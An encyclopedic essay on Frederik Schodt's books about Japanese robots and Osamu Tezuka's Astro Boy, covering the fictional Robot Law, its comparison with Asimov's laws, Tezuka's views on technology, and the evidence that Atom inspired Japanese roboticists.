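# Frederik Schodt on Osamu Tezuka, Astro Boy and Japan's robots

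## Who is Frederik Schodt, and what are his two books about?

Frederik L. Schodt (born 1950) is an American writer, translator and conference interpreter, best known for bringing manga, or Japanese comics, to English-language readers. Two of his books deal with robots. *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) is a study of how Japan became the world's leading maker and user of robots. *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007) is about a fictional robot boy called Atom and the artist who drew him, Osamu Tezuka. Together the books helped spread, in English, the idea that a children's comic contributed to Japan's ease with real robots.

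### Tezuka and Atom

Tezuka (1928–1989) qualified as a physician and became the most celebrated manga artist of his century. Branwyn (2026) writes in *New documentary explores the astonishing legacy of manga pioneer Osamu Tezuka* that he reportedly drew well over 150,000 pages. The documentary's makers hope to finish it for the 2028 centennial of his birth.

Atom first appeared in 1951 as a supporting character in *Ambassador Atom*, a serial in the boys' magazine *Shonen* about a near-future country that used nuclear power for peaceful ends, including building humanlike robots. The plot was too complicated and the magazine dropped the serial after a year, according to Scrmbl's *Astro Boy Is the Key to Everything*, but young readers had taken to Atom, who appeared halfway through. In 1952 he got his own series, *Tetsuwan Atomu*, or *Mighty Atom*, which ran until 1968. The 1963 television version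 was Japan's first weekly animated series, according to the review blog Experiments in Manga. Tezuka sold it to the United States, where the show and its hero became *Astro Boy*. A colour remake followed in 1980.

In *Astro Boy*, a scientist loses his young son in an accident, builds a robot in the boy's image, and then rejects it. A second scientist takes in the robot, Atom, and teaches him to live like a boy. Atom can fly, has the strength of 100,000 horsepower, and thinks and feels. He goes to school, and according to a summary by the Japanese research institute ATR (2003), he wins acceptance among people by working for good relations between humans and robots. Acceptance is hard to win because the robots of his world face open bigotry and must obey ten rules called the Robot Law. SF Encyclopedia's *Astro Boy* describes a television episode in which a man stirs up attacks on robots because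 he believes they murdered his mother. He does not know that she was a robot and that humans killed her.

A machine with a mind and a conscience was new in Japan. In *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), the historian Ito (2010) surveys robots in Japanese popular fiction from before and after the war. The earlier ones were mostly either mechanical figures with little or no intelligence, or artificial people of synthetic flesh who could think. In a 1939 novel by Juza Unno, the founding father of Japanese science fiction, a Russian scientist uses the robot "Mister F.", a copy of a Japanese boy, as a weapon. Unno came closer to Atom in 1940 with Princess Olga, a highly able assistant with vacuum tubes and an "electric brain", but she has no personality and cannot make friends. Computers were almost unknown in Japan when Atom appeared, so they cannot explain the change. Ito attributes it to a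 mix of Japanese and foreign influences and to a post-war faith that science, symbolized by atomic energy, could do anything.

One of those influences was *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". Tezuka read it in 1938, according to William Benzon on the blog New Savanna (2010). According to Otaku USA Magazine's review, *Astroboy Essays* (2008), the influences Schodt lists include the war, the American occupation, the cartoons of Walt Disney and Max Fleischer, and a *Pinocchio* staged by the Takarazuka Revue, an all-female musical theatre company.

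### How Schodt came to the subject

Schodt's father was an American diplomat, and the family moved to Japan in 1965, when Schodt was fifteen. He learned Japanese in earnest later, at International Christian University in Tokyo. In a 2002 interview for the publisher Dark Horse Comics, he told Shawna Ervin-Gore that his roommates there read fat manga magazines instead of their textbooks, and that he took up the habit as a way to study Japanese. A dormitory friend lent him five volumes of *Phoenix*, Tezuka's most literary work.

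In 1977 Schodt and three friends, who called their translation group Dadakai, went to Tezuka's company to ask for permission to translate *Phoenix* into English. They expected to meet a manager, but Tezuka came in, asked why they were there and agreed on the spot, as Schodt recalls in the 2025 interview *Manga Ambassador Frederik Schodt*. From then until Tezuka died, Schodt interpreted for him on his visits to the United States and Canada. They once missed a plane in San Francisco because they were so absorbed in talking at the gate. Tezuka wrote the foreword to Schodt's first book, *Manga! Manga!* (1983), and gave him a formal interview for the robot book. In March 2002 Dark Horse began publishing Schodt's 23-volume translation of the *Mighty Atom* manga.

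The Japan Times, reviewing *The Astro Boy Essays* in 2007, called it a work "that no one else could have written", and that seems right. Schodt heard Tezuka explain himself, in Japanese and off duty, for more than ten years. He also knows the stories closely because he had to translate every line of them. The book includes an anecdote about Tezuka meeting Walt Disney at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Tezuka liked to say that Disney had praised *Astro Boy*, and he sometimes added that Disney wished he had created it himself. Because Schodt spent so much time with Tezuka, he has a better chance than most of knowing which part of the story Tezuka exaggerated.

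Schodt is partial to his subject. He worked for Tezuka's company, has a stake in the series as its translator, and told reporters in 2024, in Anime Corner's *Manga Publishing Hall of Fame Inductee Fred Schodt on Translation*, "I'm an Astro Boy fan to the core." The animation critic Raz Greenberg found him "somewhat too forgiving" of the cheap, time-saving methods of Tezuka's studio, which gave Japanese animation a bad reputation for years. But Greenberg also credits Schodt with showing in the book that Tezuka was a poor businessman and with quoting animators who resented the standards he set.

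Schodt's friendship with Tezuka has a further limit as a source, which matters more for the subject of robots. It is good evidence of what Tezuka thought, but no evidence of what engineers had read as boys or why a factory manager bought a welding arm. Schodt had to ask people about those things, like any other reporter.

### *Inside the Robot Kingdom*

Schodt writes in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* that he got the idea for the book at the end of 1984, while touring American factories as an interpreter for visiting Japanese telecommunications companies. He noticed how few industrial robots the factories had. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does factory work such as welding or assembly. He later told the columnist Katayama, in *Meet the Man Who Predicted Japan's Humanoid Robot Craze*, that Americans had the space shuttle and the bomb and did not see why Japan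 was so obsessed with quality control. "Their factories were a mess," he said. Back in Japan, he signed up for tours at JVC, Toshiba, Hitachi and the robot maker Fanuc. The best plants had whole assembly lines of robots and hardly any people.

The title uses "Robot Kingdom", a Japanese phrase from the 1980s for the country's position in robotics. The subtitle is *Japan, Mechatronics, and the Coming Robotopia*, and "mechatronics" is a Japanese coinage for engineering that combines mechanical parts with electronic control. Schodt wanted to know why Japan led the world in putting robots to work and why the Japanese seemed so comfortable around them. He suspected that he would not find the answer by studying the machines alone. He decided that robots could stand for the whole relationship between people and technology, so he interviewed people connected with robots in both countries, went to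 international conferences, and read hundreds of books and magazines along with Japan's daily industrial newspapers. He took most of the photographs himself.

The book has eleven chapters in four parts. The first part introduces the Robot Kingdom and discusses the difficult question of what counts as a robot. The second, "Before Industrial Robots: A State of Mind", starts with a seventeenth-century mechanical tea-server and moves on to fictional robots, including Atom, and the toy industry. The third covers factories, with chapters on how Japan took up making industrial robots, how people and machines work together, and what robots contribute to national wealth. The last part is about religion and walking machines. Schodt reveals much of his answer before he discusses factories, by putting the dolls, comics and toys first and calling them a state of mind.

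Much of the text is strong reporting. At Fanuc's plant below Mount Fuji, robots made other robots through the night, and a manager told Schodt that the company no longer kept anyone there to watch. The construction firm Kajima had a machine that finished concrete as fast as three plasterers. Robots were replacing people in semiconductor clean rooms because people, whom Schodt calls "walking filth factories", shed hair, skin and moisture. Schodt also met Ichiro Kato, whose humanoid Wabot read sheet music through a camera and played the organ with its hands and feet at the 1985 Expo.

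In the spring of 1986 Schodt visited the engineer Masahiro Mori, who had written a book on robots and Buddhism. Mori lit a marker pen with a cigarette lighter and announced with delight that it was really a lamp. He also told Schodt that "to learn the Buddhist way is to perceive oneself as a robot". A book based on interviews with enthusiasts is poorly suited to showing how far one professor's Buddhism can account for a national industry.

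### *The Astro Boy Essays*

Stone Bridge Press published the second book in July 2007. It is short, at 248 pages, and consists of eight self-contained essays for general readers. The first, "A National Icon", describes the festivities of April 2003, the month Atom is born in the story. They included parades, fireworks, robot exhibitions, and a portrait of him made of 100,000 tulips. The next two essays cover the creation of the character and his world, and two more cover the television series in Japan and its move to America.

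One essay, "An Interface Between Man and Robot", covers robots and technology, including Atom's influence on researchers. The next, "A Medley of Messages", discusses the messages in the stories, and the last, "A Complicated Relationship", discusses Tezuka's mixed feelings about his most famous creation. People cite the book for its material on engineers, but most of it is about comics and cartoons.

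Greenberg considered *The Astro Boy Essays* the first book in English entirely about Tezuka, though it views him through a single work, and thought the chapter on the American broadcasts was the best. Lance Eaton, in a Foreword Reviews piece also titled *The Astro Boy Essays*, wanted a short history of manga and animation to put Tezuka in context, and found that without one "the full picture remains elusive".

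### Good reviews, few buyers

The first reviews of the robot book came from people more interested in machines than in Japan. In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) reviewed it for the *Washington Post* alongside *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec predicted that robots would match every human ability within fifty years and then take over the universe. Perrin called Moravec's book lurid and Schodt's "mainly a sober account", but he used Schodt's book to support Moravec's prediction, reasoning that if robots were already running factories at night, Moravec might have a point.

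Moravec (1990) also praised the book, in a review for *American Scientist*. He compared Schodt's task to that of a reporter in the Age of Discovery, trying to work out what the voyages would mean while the ships were still at sea, and concluded that he had "done it excellently". Moravec repeated Schodt's contrast between Japanese acceptance and American suspicion of robots without questioning it. Joseph Engelberger, the American known as the father of the industrial robot, told Western industrialists that, if they wanted to keep up with their Japanese rivals, Schodt's book would teach them more than any practical handbook. Schodt prints that on his own website, so it is only an endorsement, though Engelberger knew the industry. *Library Journal* put the book on its list of the best science and technology titles of 1988. All this is respectable testimony that Schodt got the robots right, but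 it doesn't test his account of the culture.

Few people bought the book. Schodt remembers seeing it on the one-dollar rack of a San Francisco bookshop, and Katayama says it went out of print in 1992. Chris Baker, an editor at *Wired*, told her that it had come out ten years too early, before Honda's walking humanoid ASIMO and Sony's robot dog AIBO made the subject fashionable. But according to *The Shock of the Newtype*, an editor at Del Rey asked Schodt, after reading it, to translate the novels of *Gundam*, a saga about giant piloted robots.

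Scholars kept using Schodt's 1988 book. In a 2010 footnote, Ito calls it a standard work on the history of fictional robots in Japanese popular culture, though he refers readers who want the fullest treatment of the years before 1945 to two Japanese volumes by Haruki Inoue. He also lists *The Astro Boy Essays* among the English studies of Tezuka. His recommendation of the 1988 book applies only to the part on fictional robots, not to Schodt's explanation of the factories.

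### Schodt's later views

Schodt reissued *Inside the Robot Kingdom* as an e-book in 2011, with the text unaltered and a new preface, which he touched up in 2023, thirty-five years after the first edition. In the preface, he recalls that people in Japan in the mid-1980s felt the twenty-first century would be theirs, and that many Western executives gloomily agreed. He concedes that Japan's bubble economy then burst and that the United States led the internet revolution with its software and networks. But he maintains that Japan was still a Robot Kingdom, a world leader in industrial robots and a pioneer of appealing humanoid and animal-like ones, and that its fantasy robots had become popular on screens in other countries too. He still looks forward to the robotopia of the book's subtitle, with "intelligent, humanoid robots that will live among us and help us".

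When asked about his ability to predict the future, Schodt told Katayama, "I haven't actually predicted anything very accurately in life." He said he had only noticed a couple of obvious trends.

He returned to robots in *My Heart Sutra* (2020), a book about a Buddhist scripture. *The Metaphysical Can Opener* (Schodt, 2020), an extract from the book, describes his visit to Mindar, an android in the form of the bodhisattva Kannon that preaches at the Kodai-ji temple in Kyoto and reportedly cost nearly a million dollars. Its face and hands have lifelike skin, while its arms and chest are bare motors and wires. Schodt took this for a concession to Mori, who had warned in 1970 that people warm to robots as the robots grow more lifelike, until a near-perfect copy suddenly repels them. Mori named this dip the "uncanny valley". Schodt reported that the sermon lasted about 25 minutes and was the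 same every time, with no artificial intelligence behind it. The questions put to it came from a filmed audience projected on the wall.

His remarks on AI since then mostly concern his own trade, translation. In 2024 he told reporters that the use of AI in manga translation was inevitable and had surely begun, whether or not translators admitted it. He answered doubts that AI could handle the pictures by saying that manga draws on a finite stock of expressions, and that developers could train models on the images along with the words, as Anime Corner reports. A year later, in *Manga Ambassador Frederik Schodt*, he said that AI "spells the end for translation as a profession" and that he expected it to do 90 per cent of the work eventually, with people left to check and polish.

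## What does Schodt say about the Robot Law and Tezuka's misgivings?

Schodt lists the ten rules of the Robot Law in both of his books. Two protect people: robots must serve humanity, and they must not harm or kill a human being. Five cover a robot's identity and movements. A robot must call its human maker "father", and it may not go abroad without permission, switch between male and female, or alter its face to become a different robot. An adult robot may not turn into a child. The other three concern property. Robots may make anything except money, they must not destroy people's homes or tools, and they may not reassemble a robot that a human has taken apart, so they cannot undo an owner's decision to scrap a machine. The fan wiki TV Tropes lists all ten in roughly these terms. In *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, the historian of technology Krebs (2006)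 cites three of the rules from Schodt's 1988 book: the bans on harming people, leaving the country without permission and changing sex. All three agree with the wiki's list.

Only the ban on harming people is a safety rule in the usual sense. Most of the other rules resemble regulations that a suspicious government might impose on a minority. Robots need a permit to leave the country, and they may not change their sex or disguise themselves.

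The law's wording varies between translations, and some differences matter. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, the anthropologist Robertson (2016) cites *The Astro Boy Essays* and a 1977 publication by Tezuka's studio for a version in which male and female robots may never change "roles", and a robot may not change its appearance or identity "without permission". She points out that the second rule would seem to allow a robot to change gender if the authorities approved. The wiki's list doesn't include the exception for permission.

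The first rule varies more between versions. In the English list, robots must serve people. The Japan scholar Wagner, in *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, takes her version from Susanne Phillipps's German study of Tezuka's manga, and it says that robots are born to make people happy. Serving people mostly means doing what they ask, but to make them happy a robot has to work out what would do so, and may have to refuse a request.

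Jun Okumura, a former Japanese trade official, also says the robots exist to make humans happy, but he describes a longer code. *The Meaning of Robots* (Okumura, 2014) lists thirteen articles in the Robot Act of Atom's world. Under one, all robots are free and may live as equals, but only "insofar as it serves the purpose". Under the next, a robot that leaves the country and acts without permission from the Ministry of Robots will lose its energy supply indefinitely or be dismantled. So either Tezuka changed the code as he went along or the stories contain more than one version, and the familiar ten rules are not all of the robot law in Atom's world.

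### Tezuka's rules and Asimov's

Readers usually compare the Robot Law with the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Asimov introduced the first law in a story of May 1941 and stated all three in "Runaround", in March 1942.

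Neither Krebs nor Wagner dates the first appearance of Tezuka's code, but it must be later than Asimov's laws because Atom did not exist until 1951. It is less clear whether Tezuka knew those laws when he wrote his own. TV Tropes says, without giving a source, that he "reportedly" disliked them because they implied that a thinking robot could not be a person, and that he wrote his own in response. The two codes share little beyond the ban on harming people, which a writer could easily think of independently.

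Robertson calls Asimov's laws universal and abstract, and Tezuka's more concerned with humans and robots living together in a conventional family. The rule about calling one's maker "father" supports her reading, though the rules on money and foreign travel concern the state more than the family. Okumura considers Tezuka's laws harsher than Asimov's, and he is clearly right if we include the penalties.

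Unlike Asimov's laws, which are ranked to settle conflicts between them, Tezuka's ten have no order of priority. They include a duty not to cause harm, but no explicit duty to prevent it or to obey orders.

### Atom's illegal journey

Krebs recounts a story in which these gaps cause trouble, which he read in German as "Die Geistermaschine" ("The Ghost Machine"). A criminal abroad is holding Professor Ochanomizu, the scientist who took Atom in. Robots may not leave the country without permission, so Atom breaks the law by leaving secretly to save the professor.

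Krebs reads the story as one of several that show the limits of "an all too rigid, rule-based robot ethic". He argues that no simple program could cover all the situations of everyday life, let alone the exceptional ones. He also thinks Atom's disobedience shows the central conflict in building autonomous robots, which is that a machine becomes autonomous only by overcoming fixed rules and central control.

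The story is a good argument against a bad rule, and it shows how a law meant to control robots can defeat its declared purpose of making people happy, but it doesn't show that rules as such must fail. Atom's difficulty comes from a travel ban with no exception for emergencies, in a code that doesn't rank its laws. A legislator could fix that with one more sentence. One of Asimov's robots would face no dilemma here, because his first law forbids it to stand by while someone comes to harm and overrides any order to stay at home, and none of his laws mentions borders. To show that rules as such must fail, the story would have to give Atom a choice that no sensible redrafting could settle, for example between harming one person and letting another die.

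Krebs's claim about autonomy is better supported. Atom can break the Robot Law, so for him at least it works like a statute rather than a program. Okumura's penalties also suggest this, since nobody needs to threaten a machine that cannot disobey. Krebs writes that the Robot Law keeps other robots from defending themselves even when they recognize that people are misusing them, and that they end up as the victims. But he also mentions robots in "The Greatest Robot on Earth" that refuse immoral orders, so Atom is not the only exception.

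All this is hard to reconcile with something Schodt said while promoting *The Astro Boy Essays* in 2007. "To Tezuka, robots couldn't do good or evil unless they're programmed by humans," he told the columnist Jeff Yang, in an interview excerpted by his publisher, Stone Bridge Press. He added that humans are not hardwired, and that the power to choose between good and evil is what makes us human.

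That is a fair description of many robots in the stories. In "Frankenstein", which ran from November 1952 to April 1953, a villain uses a malfunctioning factory robot to commit crimes until Atom defeats it and turns it into a good robot. The description fits Atom's rival Gigantor even better. Gigantor, a giant robot in another popular manga of the 1950s, fought for whoever controlled him. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010), an essay in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, contrasts Gigantor, whose controllers decide what is right for him, with Atom, who thinks for himself. When other robots rebel against humans, Atom often cannot decide whose side to take.

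Schodt's remark holds for the ordinary robots in Atom's world but not for Atom. His maker gave him a program for telling good people from bad, which one could cite in Schodt's defense, but Atom can't work out whether to break the law just from knowing that Ochanomizu is good and the criminal is bad. He has to decide that himself, and by Schodt's own test the decision makes him human.

### What Tezuka said about science

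*War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* traces Tezuka's fear of the misuse of science to an air raid he survived as a teenager. He was working in an army arsenal in Osaka, where his supervisors punished him for drawing comics by sending him up a watchtower to look out for American bombers. During the raid, a bomb struck the roof two metres below him and killed the people sheltering under the building.

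In a passage from *The Astro Boy Essays* that Wagner quotes, Tezuka says Japan lost the war "because of science and technology". He recalls that while the Americans were dropping atomic bombs, the Japanese military was sending balloons of bamboo and paper across the Pacific to start forest fires. "We developed an inferiority complex about science," he says. This is at least as good a reason for wanting more science as for distrusting it, though people often list it among his misgivings. Wagner reads Atom as Tezuka's attempt to overcome the complex by imagining what Japanese high technology could do.

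Tezuka had another grievance, unrelated to machines. Schodt reports that American soldiers beat him during the occupation. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* describes only one soldier, who hit Tezuka for trying to stop him from tearing up a picture that Tezuka had drawn to sell to the troops. The essay connects the incident with Tezuka's sense of how absurd it is for different races to fight.

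According to Wagner, who relies here on *The Astro Boy Essays*, Tezuka later explained several times that he had meant the relations between robots and humans as a parable of discrimination against people who look or think differently. He also said that he was much more pessimistic about technology than readers supposed, but that his publishers and many letter writers and interviewers had pressed him to be positive about it. Schodt also reports that in 1967 Tezuka denied ever having meant to portray a glorious scientific civilization.

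Tezuka grew blunter with time. In a memoir published after his death, which Wagner cites, he called the endless talk of a rosy technological future in *Mighty Atom* wrong and a nuisance (*meiwaku*). He complained that most readers saw only a 100,000-horsepower champion of justice and missed his message that science and technology, including robots, could damage people's humanity. He similarly corrected a group of robot researchers in 1986. *MESSAGE FOR EARTH Science Our Last Chance*, a page on the official Tezuka website, quotes an essay he wrote about Atom for the *Weekly Yomiuri*, in which he warned that computers might free people from work only to make them "mere slaves of computers". He added that robots might then become the real people of the future.

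### What is in the stories

Krebs, who read a selection of the stories, formed nearly the opposite impression. He calls Tezuka's twenty-first century "quite technically euphoric" and its attitude to technology uncritical. In the stories he discusses, the people who build and use robots cause the serious conflicts, while the robots are neutral tools or partners. He thinks this reflects the familiar belief that science is neither good nor bad in itself.

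His examples do support what Tezuka said about discrimination. In one, voters elect a robot president and a human opposition tries to seize power illegally. In another, a robot politician demands a day off for robots, called Machine Day, and human opponents threaten to throw the country into chaos. The robots win their rights in both. In a third, surgeons gradually turn an injured detective into a machine. He protests at first and then accepts it, which Krebs takes to mean that Tezuka saw no fundamental difference between people and robots. The theme goes back to *Ambassador Atom*, in which refugees from an exploded planet arrive on Earth. They are identical to Earth's inhabitants except for their bigger ears. The two populations get along until food runs short, then start fighting. Atom, who belongs to neither side, makes peace by arranging for half of each to leave and look for another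 planet.

So Tezuka did not invent the parable in hindsight. His claim to have been a pessimist about technology needs more evidence, and the best of it comes from Akihiro Yamamoto, in a chapter of Jawinski and Richter's *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan* (2024). Yamamoto went through the *Mighty Atom* stories of the 1950s to see how they portray nuclear energy. Critics have often treated Atom as a symbol of Japan's naive faith in the peaceful atom, and Yamamoto found a good deal that doesn't fit:

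- In "The Red Cat" (1953), Ochanomizu repairs Atom and accidentally turns his power up too high. Atom glows, sets fire to whatever he holds, and would kill anyone who touched him with radiation. Ochanomizu compares his body to an atomic bomb.
- In "Atom at the Equator" (1953), Atom follows a message in a bottle to a secret uranium mine. The miners are human because robots would rust there, and a miner tells him that people work for five years and then, sooner or later, die.
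- In "Coral Reef Adventures" (1954), a fishing crew falls ill after passing a radioactive ship full of animals left over from a hydrogen bomb test. Atom, who has asked for a heart that can feel fear, is too frightened to rescue the animals in the next test until his old heart returns.
- In "Atlas" (1956), engineers use nuclear energy to clear the Japanese Alps for farmland, and after ten years of this Mount Fuji erupts.

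The third story came out a few months after an American bomb test at Bikini Atoll exposed the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat to fallout, so Tezuka was following the news. The first two are more telling because he drew them before that test set off Japan's mass movement against nuclear weapons. "Atlas" is the most surprising because its disaster comes from a peaceful project, at a time when newspapers were promoting the peaceful atom and a touring exhibition on the subject was drawing crowds that would total 2.6 million. Tezuka also had little freedom to address such subjects in a boys' magazine. Yamamoto notes that artists and editors kept real social problems out of children's comics, and that no survivors of Hiroshima or Nagasaki appear in *Mighty Atom*.

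This is enough to reject "uncritical" as a description of the 1950s stories. Krebs doesn't discuss any of the four, and he wrote before Schodt published *The Astro Boy Essays*. He cites Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) for the claim that the comics were meant to support post-war enthusiasm for technology and so help the country recover. If Krebs read it correctly, Schodt gave much more weight to Tezuka's doubts in *The Astro Boy Essays* than in the earlier book.

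But Yamamoto's evidence also has limits. It concerns radiation and bombs, and shows little about what Tezuka thought of robots. Yamamoto also finds bright, innocent pictures of the future in the same stories, which seem to balance the dark ones. He describes the idea behind "Frankenstein", that science is good or evil depending on its use, as modern but naive. That is close to what Krebs found. Yamamoto writes that the negative side of nuclear energy gradually disappeared from the series from the 1960s, as the television version made Atom a friend to every child and the public's fear of peaceful nuclear power faded.

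### Memory or revision?

Tezuka had real doubts from early on. In 1951, the year he created Atom, he also published *The Future World*, in which two nuclear powers poison the Earth's atmosphere and humanity survives only because of a lucky chemical reaction. He made his 1967 statement while *Mighty Atom* was still running, so it cannot have been a regret of old age. Wagner concludes that readers found a message of technological optimism that Tezuka had never intended and in fact rejected.

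That goes too far, because it relies on Tezuka's later account of his intentions, and his memory was not reliable. He recalled choosing the name Atom after a hydrogen bomb test on Christmas Island made him wish that people would use such science for peace. Yamamoto points out that Britain held its first test there in 1957, and that even the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, came after *Ambassador Atom* had finished. Yamamoto suggests that Tezuka was thinking of newspaper reports from 1951 that predicted such a test. Even with the date corrected, his recollection is hopeful. He was imagining a country that put atomic energy to good use, and in 1960 he named Atom's little sister Uran, after uranium.

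Tezuka's later robot designs were hopeful too. In 1970, three years after denying that he had set out to glorify science, he designed a robot pavilion for the Osaka Expo. Its cheerful machines, including one that took photographs and one that played games, were meant to show that people and robots could get along easily. He also kept redrawing Atom's insides, and by the 1980s he had added the latest sensors and semiconductors. He complained in his memoir that readers had missed his warnings, and the works he cited as proof included *Phoenix* and the medical series *Black Jack*, neither of which is about Atom.

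Tezuka probably began *Mighty Atom* with both hope for science and fear of what people would do with it, then came to stress that fear as everyone else celebrated his optimism. Wagner herself quotes Ito's judgment that Tezuka linked technological optimism with the social visions of his day as no author had before him.

It is harder to say how much of the optimism to blame on the publishers, since the main evidence is Tezuka's own account. Commercial pressure certainly existed. Before Atom appeared in the magazine, its young readers were invited to choose their favourite from several designs for him, which Phillipps cites as an example of the public dictating to popular culture. The timing also fits, because the dark episodes became less common as television and merchandise made Atom more valuable. But editors in the 1950s had printed the stories of the dying uranium miners and the eruption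 of Mount Fuji, and Yamamoto blames the later change on the public mood and the limits of children's entertainment, not on instructions from a publisher.

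## Did Atom lead Japanese engineers to build robots?

Schodt answers this question more cautiously than many people who quote him. When Ervin-Gore asked him in 2002 whether characters like Atom had inspired Japan's technology, he replied that it was "pretty difficult to make direct connections that way". But he added that "the case can be made" that such characters presented technology in a friendlier light to young Japanese, many of whom became technologists and scientists. He said he had written this in *Inside the Robot Kingdom*.

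That claim is about general attitudes to technology. A boy who grew up fond of technology because of Atom could still have chosen to design televisions instead of robots. Earlier in the same interview, though, Schodt made a bolder claim, that Atom had "quite an influence, believe it or not, on researchers of robotics", and this is the one that spread. In MIT Technology Review's *Japan's Friendly Robots* (1999), the Australian roboticist Alex Zelinsky asks why Japan is so keen on humanlike machines, and the article's answer is that a cartoon inspired the researchers. It quotes Schodt's 1988 book in support, but in that passage Schodt says only that Atom and robots became linked "in the public mind" with a wonderful future.

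### The evidence in Schodt's books

Schodt's best-known quotation on this question comes from Ryoza Kato of Toa University (not Ichiro Kato, who built the Wabot). "We are the Mighty Atom Generation," he said in the *Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan*. He explained that he and his colleagues had grown up with Atom in comics and animation, so making something that could walk seemed like great fun. Krebs takes the remark from page 83 of *Inside the Robot Kingdom*.

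*The Astro Boy Essays* adds two more pieces of evidence, both of which Wagner cites. By the mid-1960s, publishers were illustrating textbooks on computers and factory automation with pictures of Atom, often expecting that he would become a subject of research. This is the best evidence for Schodt's cautious claim, because it dates from the period and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It shows that publishers expected Atom to make automation appealing, but not that he did, and students who open a textbook on automation have usually chosen the subject already.

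Some scientists also speak of an "Astro Boy effect", the supposed influence of *Mighty Atom* on children who later became robot researchers. Wagner reports a related argument by the science journalist Nobukazu Tajika, who wrote in 2001 that Japan did not have especially many scientists for its population but did have a disproportionate number in robotics. Tajika took this as proof of the field's popularity. He may be right, but a country that leads the world in making robots will also have more jobs and research money in robotics.

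### Asada, Honda and the Atom Project

Minoru Asada, a leading roboticist at Osaka University, recalled that reading the comics and watching the television series made him curious about what human beings are. "I still am ... and that's why I build robots," he said. Krebs quotes him from Timothy Hornyak's 2006 book on Japanese robots.

The most famous story comes from Honda. According to Wagner, ASIMO's chief developer, Masato Hirose, said that the company's president ordered his engineers in 1986 to "Build an Astro Boy!" The complete manga stood on a shelf in the laboratory, and the engineers used it as inspiration, though not as a blueprint. The date is about right. MIT Technology Review describes a secret ten-year, $100 million project that ended in late 1996, when Honda unveiled a walking robot called P-2. Krebs puts the start in 1985.

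The source of the story is less clear. Wagner's bibliography doesn't list Masato Hirose. It lists an interview with a different roboticist, Shigeo Hirose, but the page Wagner cites falls outside that interview, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact words of the order. Even if they are accurate, the order would show what kind of machine the president wanted, but not why a car maker would spend $100 million on it. The man running Honda in 1986 would also already have been an adult when Atom reached television.

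The proposed Atom Project would have gone further than Honda. Its supporters wanted massive public funding over three decades to develop a robot with the mental, physical and emotional abilities of a five-year-old. Mitsuo Kawato, who directed the computational neuroscience laboratories at ATR in Kyoto, compared its ambition to that of the Apollo programme. Krebs writes that the project was meant to free scientists from short-term demands for useful results, and that nobody asked why anyone should build such a robot.

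Here Atom did supply the research goal, but invoking him also helped make the case for a very large grant. In the same year, Takahashi (2003) wrote in ATR's newsletter that several generations who had grown up watching *Astro Boy* were now developing Japan's robots. Takahashi was introducing an issue about the institute's own robots, and suggested that they might give readers "a glimpse of Atom". An institute looking for support had good reason to present its work as fulfilling a national childhood dream.

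### Tezuka declines the credit

In 1986 the *Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan* printed "The World of Astro Boy and Robotics", a discussion between Tezuka and six researchers. Wagner writes that Tezuka used it to address myths of interpretation surrounding Atom. The researchers repeatedly stressed how much the character had influenced their work, but Tezuka rejected this. He thought the human wish to create a likeness of oneself was the real reason they developed humanoid robots.

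Wagner's source is the catalogue of a 2002 exhibition that Tezuka's company organized with the publisher of the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper. The company earned money from Atom's fame, so it had good reason to advertise his influence. That makes the catalogue's report that Tezuka denied this influence believable.

Tezuka was not necessarily right. He knew what he had meant by the stories, but the engineers were better placed to explain their own motives. His explanation, that all people want to make copies of themselves, is also too general to account for why Japanese laboratories built more humanoid robots than others did. However, the six researchers were talking to Tezuka for publication, so they were likely to be generous about his influence. The exchange shows that roboticists were naming Atom as an inspiration in the mid-1980s and that Tezuka was unconvinced.

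Ryoza Kato's remark about the "Mighty Atom Generation" may come from this same discussion, since it appeared in the same journal before Schodt's 1988 book and fits the subject. Krebs gives no issue or date for it, so the link is only probable. The date of the discussion is also uncertain. Wagner says March 1986, but the online contents list of the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan (1986) has a likely candidate in issue 3, dated 15 June. This is a six-page item with no title or author, in an issue that also includes Ishihara and Kaneko (1986), *The Robots in Science Fiction*. Wagner may have mistaken the issue number for the month. If Kato was one of the six in the discussion, then his remark and the researchers' tributes to Tezuka are a single piece of evidence, although writers cite them separately.

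### Why the testimony proves little

These accounts all come from adults who became roboticists and are looking back on their childhoods. No one seems to have asked Japanese chemists or accountants of the same age the same question. *Mighty Atom* was so popular that many of them would also remember it fondly. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether Atom drew boys into robotics or whether future roboticists just liked it as much as other children did.

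Some of the interviewers were also looking for a particular answer. Wagner describes a 2002 book in which the manga critic Yoshihiro Yonezawa explicitly asked robot developers how robot manga had influenced their work. The book came out just before Atom's fictional birthday in April 2003, when interest in him peaked. Wagner counted more than 300 articles about Atom that year in the *Asahi Shimbun* and its weekly magazine *AERA*, 97 in April alone. In a 2007 talk that Wagner quotes, Ito noted that the stories mention the birthday only once, briefly, and that by then children preferred newer characters. He called the revival a kind of "cultural engineering", in which companies and researchers used Atom to bring back the post-war optimism about science.

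Kemiksiz (2019), in *Materials of Imagination*, an anthropological study of Japanese humanoid robots, found that many roboticists, especially those early or midway through their careers, avoid giving personal opinions on popular culture in academic settings. This also biases the quotable statements about Atom, which come mostly from senior and well-known people who are used to explaining their field to the public.

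But roboticists were already naming Atom as an inspiration in the 1980s, long before his 2003 birthday made it good publicity, and their affection for him was surely real. It is still doubtful whether they would have chosen a different career without him. Ito traces Atom to the post-war faith in science, which could have led boys into engineering whether or not they read comics.

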